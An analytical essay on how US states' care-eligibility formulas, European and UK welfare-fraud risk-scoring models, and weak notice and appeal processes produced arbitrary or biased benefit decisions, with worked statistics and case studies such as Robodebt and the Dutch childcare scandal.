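| New Jersey | Match one of three profiles | Does not qualify |
| Missouri | Score 18 points out of 129 | Does not qualify, with 9 |
| Washington, DC | Score 9 points out of 31 | Does not qualify, with 7 |

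These differences arise because the states disagree about what counts as needing care. Measurement error can't explain them, because the answers were identical. This person was far above the threshold in Mississippi but had only half the required points in Missouri.

Unlike a points system, where one need can make up for another, a system of profiles requires particular combinations of needs, so a person with severe needs can still fail to match any profile. In New Jersey, for example, people without cognitive problems qualify only if they need at least limited assistance (a rating of 3) with three daily activities. Someone in this group who depends completely on others for two activities but needs only supervision with the rest would not qualify.

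Each formula also ignores ratings below its own minimum. Washington, DC, counts an activity from a rating of 1, which means a person can manage alone once someone has set things up. Nebraska starts at 2, and Missouri at 3 for everything except eating. But a low minimum does not make it easy to qualify. DC gives one point for any rating from 1 to 3, so a person who needs limited assistance with three activities scores 3 of the required 9 points. The same ratings would be enough in New Jersey. To qualify in DC on three activities alone, a person would need a rating of 5 on each.

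Some needs count only in combination with others. In Missouri, people who have trouble making themselves understood get points for it only if they also have some difficulty making decisions. A man whose stroke has damaged his speech but not his judgement would get none. DC's formula uses no questions from the questionnaire's cognition section. When advocates objected that the formula failed to account for dementia, the agency answered that it measured behaviours and abilities that often correspond to symptoms of dementia. In the first ten months of the new system, DC reassessed 1,591 people, and 14% of them lost their care at home.

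Turning a regulation into code can also change its meaning. Nebraska's regulations refer to bathing every part of the body, but interRAI's bathing question excludes the back and hair. A woman who can't wash her own back could therefore need help under the regulations but still be rated independent.

Missouri provides a more direct comparison, because it applies the same regulations to nursing homes and to care at home. Nursing home assessors consider a person's current balance problems, while the formula for care at home counts only problems from the past three days. A person who misses one of the weekly sessions their therapist prescribed can get 3 points towards a nursing home place that week but none towards care at home. Osman and colleagues point out that federal law requires the same standard for both. In these cases, the stricter result for care at home comes from how Missouri wrote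 its formula, not from any difference in the person's needs.

### What a three-day window misses

For most daily activities, interRAI's assessors record the most help a person needed at any time in the past three days. This look-back period works well for people whose needs are steady, but when a person's condition fluctuates, the result can depend on the date of the visit.

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis has a five-day flare-up every 30 days and needs little help in between. If the flare-up lasts L days, the look-back period w days and the whole cycle T days, a visit on a random day will pick it up with probability

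(L + w − 1)/T

For her, that is 7/30, or 23%, with a three-day period and 11/30, or 37%, with a seven-day period. Two nurses who visited on the same good day would agree perfectly about her, so a study of agreement between assessors could find the questionnaire highly reliable and miss the problem.

The assessment can also overstate the woman's needs. Because the nurse records the most help needed during the period, a visit just after a flare-up makes her appear to need that much help all month. Using a longer period would identify more people like her but would also count more brief illnesses as lasting needs.

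Before DC adopted the interRAI questionnaire in 2018, its assessments covered the past seven days instead of three. The city's agency defended the shorter period partly by saying that people remember recent events more accurately, and said that anyone whose past three days had been unusual could ask for another date or a new assessment. The point about memory is reasonable, and the questionnaire looks back 90 days for falls, which people presumably remember better than how much help they had with dressing. But only people who know about the three-day rule would know to ask for another date, and the agency said its licence with interRAI prevented it from posting the questionnaire and manual online, where interRAI sells them for $71.95.

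### Missouri's successive drafts

In 2017, as part of an effort to reduce spending, Missouri's legislature raised the score required for care at home from 21 points to 24. State officials worried that people who should have kept their care were losing it. They began designing a new formula with its own scale and, unusually, published their drafts.

Upturn and Legal Services of Eastern Missouri tested the first draft of the formula, from December 2018, on a sample of past assessments and estimated that it would disqualify as many as 66% of the people who were then eligible. The state hired the consulting firm Mercer to examine a later draft, version 2.2, and Mercer put the figure at 19%. The state revised the formula again and estimated that version 2.3 would disqualify 8% to 9%. It did not commission an audit of that version, which it had fully introduced by October 2024.

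Osman and colleagues argue that if deciding who needs care were an objective task, each draft should have found a similar share of people eligible. That goes too far, because a first draft can contain mistakes, and a state should find and fix them, as Arkansas should have done. The estimates also came from three organisations, so some of the fall may reflect differences in method. But Missouri had no independent measure of need to check its drafts against, only the existing caseload and the number of people it was willing to cut off. Officials may have found an 8% loss more acceptable than a 66% loss, but that doesn't mean the people in the 8% needed care less than those who kept it.

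### Whether any such formula can be good

Osman and colleagues conclude that no good formula for the level of care exists. In their view, formulas make a political choice about who deserves care look like a technical question. They would abolish the yes-or-no test and give everyone the home care they need, with each person helping to decide which services matter most.

One reply is that standard questions help assessors agree, and the research on disability assessments also found better agreement where doctors used a standard method. This is a good argument for the questionnaire but a much weaker one for the formulas, because a state can collect reliable answers and then apply any cut-off it likes, as the five jurisdictions show. Agreement may also be worse in practice than in studies. De Liban said people in Arkansas received wildly different scores from one assessment to the next while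 their condition stayed the same, though Fries said studies suggest this is rare.

Budgets are a harder problem for Upturn. James and colleagues argue that when money is short, a state using case mix can choose which groups to cut, whereas equal cuts tend to hurt people with the greatest needs. They report that Louisiana reduced its costs this way without disproportionately harming those people. Arkansas seems to have harmed them disproportionately by lowering the ceiling on hours. Upturn accepts that resources are finite and that, without a commitment to universal care, states would replace the level-of-care test with waiting lists or smaller allotments. Arkansas's hours formula applied only to people who had already passed the eligibility test, so abolishing that test would not have helped Dobbs.

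Federal rules limit the states less than officials sometimes suggest. A state must assess people face to face with a standard method and show that care at home costs no more on average than institutional care, but it can still set generous cutoffs. By the state's own estimates, an ARChoices recipient cost little more than a third as much as someone in an institution, so the federal cost limit did not force Arkansas to cut anyone's hours.

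Upturn's conclusion also depends on counting a formula as fair and accurate only if people who need critical services get them. By that standard, a thoughtful nurse with too few hours to give out would fail too. A more useful test is whether the formula carries out a policy the state has openly adopted, without taking large amounts of care from people over small differences in their answers. Arkansas failed that test, and some of its failures were avoidable within the same budget. Fries had advised the state to let existing recipients keep their hours or to change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results.

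Upturn is most persuasive on who chooses the cut-off. Consultants told Nebraska officials that their proposed formula for elderly and physically disabled people would approve more applicants than the formulas of five other states. One official, who was more worried about wrongly refusing people than about wrongly accepting them, dismissed the comparison, saying the result "aligns with our values". That was a choice about the relative harm of wrongful denials and wrongful awards.

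Another Nebraska programme shows that the choice of questionnaire settles little. The state also introduced an interRAI assessment for people with developmental disabilities, and Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had their funding levels cut. One of them, Doug, uses a wheelchair and cannot speak. For 20 years the state had paid for an aide to stay with him at his day programme. After the cut, he watched the group's Monday bowling from the side. In May 2026 another recipient sued the state over the new system, as Legal Aid of Nebraska announced in *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026).

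## Risk scores that decide who is investigated

A learned risk score creates a second cut-off, applied before the legal one, that determines whose claim an official examines closely. Claimants can't look up this cut-off, whereas anyone who knew their own pay could redo Robodebt's arithmetic, and Missouri published the points a person needs for care at home.

A risk-scoring model learns from past claims labelled correct or incorrect, then gives each new claim a score, usually between 0 and 1. The agency sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. It can set a cut-off, such as 0.8, or take as many claims from the top of the list as its staff can handle.

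With the second method, the cut-off changes from month to month. If staff can check 100 claims a month, the hundredth-highest score might be 0.74 in a quiet month and 0.83 in a busy one. A parent who scores 0.78 would be investigated in the quiet month but not in the busy one, even though the facts in her file are the same.

The two cut-offs also affect different people. If Rosa earns 60 a week and the limit is 200, no ordinary error could change her entitlement. But if she has moved house twice and has irregular pay, the model may score her just above the cut-off for an investigation, which would delay her money.

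### What the labels record

A model trained this way estimates how likely officials would have been to mark a similar claim as incorrect. That estimate matches the chance that the claim is actually incorrect only if officials checked a representative sample of claims and judged them accurately.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have made an error. Officials check claimants at random and find 50 errors among 500 people in the first district and 10 among 100 in the second. If the agency counts every unchecked claimant as correct, the first district seems to have five times the error rate of the second. Training the risk model only on checked claims avoids this, because the error rate among them is 10% in both districts, but it works only if the checks are random.

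From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that obtained the model and its training data, found that the data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of particular groups. If tips uncover more violations than theme investigations, and more of the people reported in tips are women, the model will associate women with violations even if men break the rules just as often.

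About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample. These violations included honest mistakes as well as fraud. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, where a representative dataset would have had about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other input.

Investigations can also become training data for the next model. If one model sends investigators mainly to one group, they will find most of their errors there, and the next model will have few examples of errors from other groups. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) used the phrase "discriminatory loop" for the Dutch childcare system.

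### The Dutch risk classification model

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to score new applications for childcare and rent allowances, and changes to existing ones, before paying them out. The Dutch data protection authority described how the model worked in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. An application needed points on several indicators to score highly.

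Accounts of the cut-off differ. The authority heard that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications, but the benefits office said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then added the next highest. The office later counted nearly 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare (Dienst Toeslagen, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). That averages more than 300 childcare applications a month, so 100 can't have been the usual monthly total.

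Officials who opened a selected file could not see which indicators had raised the score. They checked the application against the law and often asked for documents. During the check, new applicants waited for their money, and people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director of the benefits office told the authority that being non-Dutch raised the score but was never enough on its own to make it high. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, added that most people selected stood out on many indicators, so changing one would probably have left them in the top group. That is reasonable for people far above the cut-off, but if two parents differ only in nationality and score 0.79 and 0.81, the non-Dutch parent has to wait for payment because of nationality alone.

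The authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on living in the country lawfully, so the administration had some reason to consider nationality when it decided a claim. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, only one for whether the applicant was Dutch, and the authority concluded that the administration could have used a less intrusive method. The administration had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, because retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

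Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, still carried some of the same information. The administration's documents describe it as a way to determine how long someone has been in the country. The junior minister's analysis found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected.

Amnesty called the system racial profiling and asked governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in risk scores for fraud. The data protection authority made the narrower finding that the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Even so, the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.39 times those for other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. These ratios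 don't show how often each group's applications contained errors.

Officials lowered or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of the selected applications. Until late 2019, a childcare file could fail over a missing document or a small unpaid share, so this high rate does not show that the model was accurate. Dienst Toeslagen compared how officials handled the files and found no sign that they treated people selected by the model more harshly than others, but it did not judge whether the decisions were right. In a sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, 221 parents had not fully answered a request for documents, and officials sent reminders to only 71 of them. In 600 files chosen because the allowance was large, officials sent reminders to 14 of the 197 parents who had not fully answered.

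About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were also recognised victims of the childcare scandal, so most of the victims must have come to officials' attention in other ways. The model may have contributed to some of those cases too, because the benefits office passed the model's scores to the team that screened fraud tips and helped start group investigations. The Dutch House of Representatives concluded in its second inquiry that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. The benefits office abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

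### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To test it, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training data, changed one characteristic for everyone in a copy, and compared how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. With everything else equal, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men.

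This design works well for isolating the effect of an input, but it can't show whether the extra suspicion was justified, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations. The city suspended the model in 2021, after it had itself found bias and failed to remove it.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. It used 15 inputs, excluded nationality, gender and age, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

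| What the test measured | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't have equal error rates on every measure. The difference between 60% and 47% may itself be partly due to bias, since the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

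Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model with more weight on some past cases and less on others, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

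Some of the gap between women and men could be due to chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

The cut-off was a clearer problem. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A hypothetical cut-off might flag 80% of faulty applications and 20% of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, 80% of its flags are correct, but if only 7% are faulty, the share of correct flags falls to 23%. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at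 finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, having spent about €500,000 on the project.

### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation from among those claiming benefit for days off work with a sick child. The agency refused to release data, but its supervisory body gave reporters the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate how often different groups of parents made mistakes.

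Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that women made no more mistakes than men in a random sample, but the model selected them for investigation over 1.5 times as often. Among parents who had made no mistake, it flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. But its flags were more often correct for people with a foreign background, and the agency could have cited that measure to argue that the model favoured them. The model selected only about 0.5% of nearly 978,000 applications, so the risk to any one parent was small.

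The agency also used a cut-off to estimate how many parents were cheating. Without establishing intent, it counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a four-day cut-off, the share would have been just over 6%.

The agency stopped using the model in mid-2025, while the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) was investigating. IMY then closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told reporters that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI law, and that it had no plans to bring it back because it now receives absence records from employers (Computer Weekly, *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). Those records can also contain errors, but they concern whether the parent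 was off work, which the benefit depends on.

Concern about unequal treatment in Sweden extends beyond this model. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and noted signs of ethnic discrimination in the decisions of many government agencies.

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. People can claim an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model's developers trained it on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, and a caseworker reviews every claim it flags.

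An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. With thousands of claims, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so this doesn't show how serious the disparities were. Nor did the department test everything. Amnesty told a parliamentary committee that its data systems did not allow it to test for bias by race or gender, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

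In July 2025, the department published a fuller assessment and promised to recalibrate the model. That October, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more models in development and testing. By August 2026, IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had reviewed the advances model, relying partly on the department's assessment.

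### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

None of these tests asked whether another model, just as accurate, would have selected other people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) called this problem predictive multiplicity, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They start with a baseline model and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher. They then define two measures:

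- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these competing models would change.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the agency switched to a single competing model.

Suppose an agency has nine alternatives to its current model, and each disagrees with it about a different 4 people out of the same 100. Discrepancy is 4%, because switching to any one alternative would change the prediction for 4 people, and ambiguity is 36%, because 36 people would get a different prediction from at least one of the alternatives.

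Marx and colleagues compared models that predicted reoffending, using records of US criminal defendants. Among models with at most 1% more error than the baseline, one changed the prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% of people had a prediction that depended on which model was used. These figures come from one dataset and simple models, so they can't be applied to welfare claims.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied what happens when developers keep the method and change only the training data. They drew many random samples from the same records, with some cases repeated and others missing, and trained a model on each. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B models split into B₀ votes one way and B₁ the other, it equals

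1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose an agency retrains its model ten times in this way and investigates everyone who scores above 0.80. Elif and Joost are invented claimants.

| Claimant | Scores from the ten models | Models that select the person | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 0.74, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.83, 0.84 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Joost | 0.29, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.34, 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.38, 0.39 | 0 | 1 |

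Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. All ten models agree about Joost because his scores are far from the cut-off, but Elif's average is exactly at the cut-off of 0.80, so whether she is investigated depends on which sample the developers used to train the model. The calculation is the same as for a nurse's measurement error, but here the variation comes from retraining the model rather than measuring Elif again. Someone who averages 0.86 is two standard deviations above the cut-off, so only about 2% of retrained models would not flag that person for investigation.

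The standard deviation will vary from person to person. A model trained on only 52 people under 27 is likely to give young people much less stable scores, which puts them at risk even when their scores are further from the cut-off.

Agencies also retrain their models. Rotterdam did so every year, and its 2020–2021 version kept only about 70% of the inputs used in 2017–2018. When the Dutch tax administration dropped the nationality indicator from its model, a non-Dutch parent's score could have fallen from one month to the next without any change in her circumstances.

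Cooper and colleagues also found that, after accounting for arbitrary predictions, error rates were close to equal across groups in most standard fairness datasets. A gap between groups in one trained model can therefore be partly an accident of training, which is a reason to retrain a model several times before concluding that it is biased or that its bias is fixed. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair in one test but unfair in the next.

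### Whether random checks or hunches are worse

Agencies that can't check everyone must choose whom to investigate, and risk scores are usually defended as better than the alternatives. Some evidence supports this. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found its model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to violations found per check, 1,000 checks would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and about 685 people would be investigated needlessly instead of 790. The UK model is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

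People who choose whom to investigate have a poor record too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In the Dutch childcare system, the 2014 odds ratio for people of foreign descent was 16.1 in the CAF team's group investigations, about twice the model's, though the team's screeners could see some of the model's scores. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to a process it knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, objected that returning to that process was also a decision.

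But these comparisons measure success by the labels, which record what officials suspected and how they applied the rules. The Dutch model probably learned which parents would fail under the all-or-nothing rule, which the Council of State abandoned in October 2019. Many of its correct predictions may have been wrongful denials by the standard that now applies, and a score that predicted such denials more accurately would do more harm.

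Random checks find less, but they give everyone the same chance of an unnecessary investigation. They also produce the only figures that can show whether a model works. Without the 1,047 random cases from Sweden, nobody could have shown that women there were no more error-prone than men. So even an agency that trusts its model should keep some of its checks random.

The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. A phone call while payments continue is a minor nuisance, but Rotterdam's investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived in a home. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by that model would receive an unnecessary letter.

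NL Times (May 2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. The case for a halt is strongest where an agency has no random sample to test its model against, because the agency can't tell whether the model is better than the hunches it replaced.

### Declining to choose when models disagree

Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should train many models, let them vote, and abstain when self-consistency is too low. Suppose an agency required a self-consistency of at least 0.75. If ten models split 9–1, their self-consistency would be 0.80 and the system would produce a decision. If they split 8–2, it would be 0.64 and the system would abstain.

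Software that decides entitlement can abstain by passing the case to an official. This doesn't work for choosing investigations, because the models disagree about whether an official should look at the case at all. If the agency investigated whenever it was unsure, it would investigate everyone like Elif. The specification therefore needs a different default, such as paying the claim and leaving the person in the pool for random checks.

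The vote alone also doesn't show why the models disagree. All ten give Elif a fairly high risk score, some just above the cut-off and some just below it. Another claimant might also split the models 5–5, but with scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.95, because the training data contained hardly anyone like him. The agency could draw lots among people close to the cut-off, like Elif, which would at least be open about the role of chance. It should ignore the other claimant's score because it contains almost no information.

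Abstaining means the agency will miss some errors near the line, and if it also slows handling, the delays will fall most heavily on groups that are rare in the training data. It also cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. Ten models trained on Dutch records from 2016 would probably all have given non-Dutch parents higher scores, so a vote among them would have shown agreement.

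## Why notices and appeals did not correct the errors

When several models make the same mistake, the person affected can often see it immediately. Someone billed by Robodebt for a fortnight when she had no work knew she had earned nothing. Appeals are meant to get that information to someone who can act on it. People could contest decisions in all four programmes, yet the errors continued for years.

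An appeal depends on six steps. The person has to receive the notice, understand the reason, find evidence and hold out until the hearing. Then someone needs the power to change the result, and the agency has to apply the ruling to similar cases. If each step worked 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all six would work about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

### Notices without reasons

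In Michigan, some people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their tax refund. Others received a notice but couldn't tell what they were accused of doing. According to the television station FOX 17, an April 2016 audit by Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people and make clear that it was questioning benefits they had received.

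Robodebt's letters went to the address or online account the department had on file, although many recipients had stopped receiving the benefit years earlier. Some first learned of their debt from a debt collector. According to the Royal Commission's overview on barnoldlaw, staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

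Ethel Jacobs argued in federal court that Arkansas had given her inadequate notice and that its programme lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Judge Marshall (2016) ruled for her on the notice and against her on the standards. The state had to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care, refer to the method, and be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health and lost services. Marshall had already declined to stop the state from using the assessment tool, so Arkansas could keep its formula if it explained the results better.

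Three years later, after Arkansas had replaced the formula, Jacquelyn Dearmore received a notice with a plan for 103 hours of care a month. She had been getting 143. She alleged that the notice neither mentioned a reduction nor gave a specific reason for one. In the federal appeals court's decision in *Elder v. Gillespie*, Chief Judge Smith (2022) wrote that beneficiaries have a clearly established right to adequate notice and saw no fundamental difference between her case and Jacobs's. The court was deciding only whether Dearmore could sue, so it assumed her account was true. The state could easily prevent such omissions by including the previous number of hours in each notice, since its own records contain that number.

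### Payslips, queues and lawyers

When Robodebt began, the department's website advised people to keep their payslips for six months, but the scheme asked for payslips up to five years old. Some employers wouldn't help, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. The Commission heard that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, and that some people felt pressured to borrow money or draw on their retirement savings to pay the debts.

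In Michigan, the obstacle was often the backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings that came before them and 21% of its decisions in other cases. The other 92% of fraud findings include some that judges modified or sent back, so that share doesn't show how many claimants were innocent, but the low rate was still a clear warning. Deb Fragel, who helped people with their appeals, described claimants taking time off work for hearings that ended in dismissal.

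Jacobs's case shows how much a lawyer can cost. Her lawyers spent 378.9 hours on it. *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, records a fee award of $75,780 for that work, plus about $8,000 in costs. The state had to pay this only because she had won. Jacobs had died by the time of the award in July 2017, so the money was due on behalf of her estate.

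Dearmore should have kept all her care while she waited for a hearing. Medicaid rules require ten days' notice of a cut, and if the person appeals in time, the state has to continue the care until the hearing. She appealed within a week and ticked the box to keep her care. The state cut her hours anyway on 1 December 2019 and restored them on 3 March, after she sued. At 40 hours a month, she missed about 120 hours of help.

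She and two other plaintiffs described the cause in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. They alleged that the state's computers were set to make a cut by the tenth day, and that several offices needed at least three business days to stop it by completing paperwork and entering data by hand. They also alleged that for nearly two years the responsible division had assigned nobody to check whether appeals were on time. They said at least 30 people who had appealed in time lost care until a lawyer stepped in. The state admitted interrupting the three plaintiffs' care but called it a mistake. If the plaintiffs' account is right, such mistakes were to be expected, because the cuts went ahead unless staff acted to stop them.

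### A department that would not recheck

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an Australian immigration case in which a man it calls Mr D lost his income after winning an appeal. He had challenged the refusal of a protection visa, and one division of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sent his application back for a new decision. A second division then said it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. Home Affairs, the immigration department, recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. In October 2023 its software therefore treated the appeal as invalid and cancelled the temporary visa that let him stay.

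His employer suspended him, which left a family with two children without income. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which was enough to reveal the error. Officials told him to apply again and then rejected two applications. When he complained, they replied that they could not review a decision they had already made, and told him to stop complaining. He got a new visa on the third attempt, more than two months after the cancellation.

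The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and the department agreed to apologise and review its safeguards. Every official who handled the case could have opened the tribunal's decision, but they treated the computer's record as settled and checked only whether each new application matched it. A benefit agency can fail in the same way if its reviewers see only the entry "recorded earnings: 205".

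### The tribunal rulings on averaging

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the same tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a legal debt. He had sent the department questions about the law and invited it to the hearing, but the department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

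Many tribunal members questioned the use of income averaging to prove a debt. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou 2024) gives the Royal Commission's count for 2016 to 2022. Members questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in about 114. The department reasoned that it could keep using averaging because the members disagreed. That was a weak excuse, because 79% of these decisions went against it. The Commission also found that the members who accepted averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful.

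The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first stage, so recipients preparing appeals couldn't cite Carney's ruling. The department did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. An appeal to the second stage would usually have produced a published decision, but a recipient who had won had no reason to appeal. The department had a strong reason not to, because a public loss could have ended the scheme rather than just one debt. In May 2018, someone in the department advised against challenging a ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

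The rulings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them, either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Averaging continued for 32 months after Carney's first decision. In the Netherlands, rulings did apply widely, but the Council of State had upheld the harsh rule.

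Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant points of law, and it can compel a department to attend. Its president can send an important question to a senior panel and has to tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou thought these powers would have stopped Robodebt soon after March 2017, though he acknowledged that the department could have offered to settle the case sent to the panel.

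Settlements could be a large gap in what agencies learn from appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that up to 81% of Centrelink cases settle at the second stage of review, and that the agencies it examined generally did not track the reasons in detail. It recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements. Without such reporting, an agency can concede to everyone who keeps appealing without finding out why they had to appeal.

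### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 5% of the people affected by those errors appeal and 90% of their appeals succeed, the agency sees 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 45 reversals. These amount to 0.45% of its decisions, although its true error rate is 10%.

In general, the reversal rate is e × a × s, where e is the error rate, a is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. A fall in any of the three makes the agency look more accurate. If the agency takes its phone number off the letters and a drops from 5% to 3%, reversals will fall to 27, although the agency has corrected no additional decisions.

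Actual appeal figures are similarly hard to interpret. In 2023–24, Services Australia processed about 3.7 million claims and the tribunal received 4,741 requests to review payment decisions, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. The tribunal changed 2,333 decisions, equivalent to about 0.06% of the claims. The comparison is rough because people also appeal against debts and cancellations. It also leaves out everyone who succeeded or gave up at the agency's internal review, and Services Australia publishes no data on those reviews.

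Appeals also reveal errors in only one direction, since people rarely appeal to say that they owe more. Until 2020, another Australian practice, income apportionment, spread earnings over more than one fortnight when Centrelink lacked details of when people had worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) reports that officials later sampled the resulting debts and found that 64% of people had been overcharged and 29% undercharged. Recipients lodged 531 appeals in the year after an Ombudsman's report on the practice, but appeals were unlikely to reveal the undercharging.

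A random audit avoids both problems. If the invented agency checks 400 of its 10,000 decisions, it should find about 40 errors. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate will usually be within 3 points of the true 10%. The margin would be almost the same if the agency had made a million decisions and checked 400.

The agency can estimate error rates more precisely by checking more cases near the cut-off. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 decisions have recorded values near the cut-off and 35% of them are wrong, compared with 3.75% of the other 8,000. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 80 cases near the cut-off and estimate their error rate to within 10 percentage points. If the agency instead draws 200 cases at random from each group and weights the results by group size, the margin of error falls to about 7 points near the cut-off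 and to 2.5 points overall.

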